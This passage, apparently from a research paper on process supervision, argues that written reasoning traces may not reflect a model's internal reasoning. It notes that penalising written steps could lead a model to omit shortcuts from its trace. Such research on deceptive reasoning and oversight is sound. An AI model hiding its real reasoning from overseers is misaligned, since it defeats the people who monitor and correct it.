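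Process supervision might also fail to reveal a model's real reasoning. Uesato and colleagues caution that a written trace does not necessarily represent the reasoning inside the network, particularly where a model might deceive. A model gains nothing by hiding its reasoning on grade-school problems, so low trace error on them is poor evidence of honesty elsewhere. Penalising written steps could even make traces less revealing, because a model can avoid the penalty for a shortcut by leaving it out of the trace.
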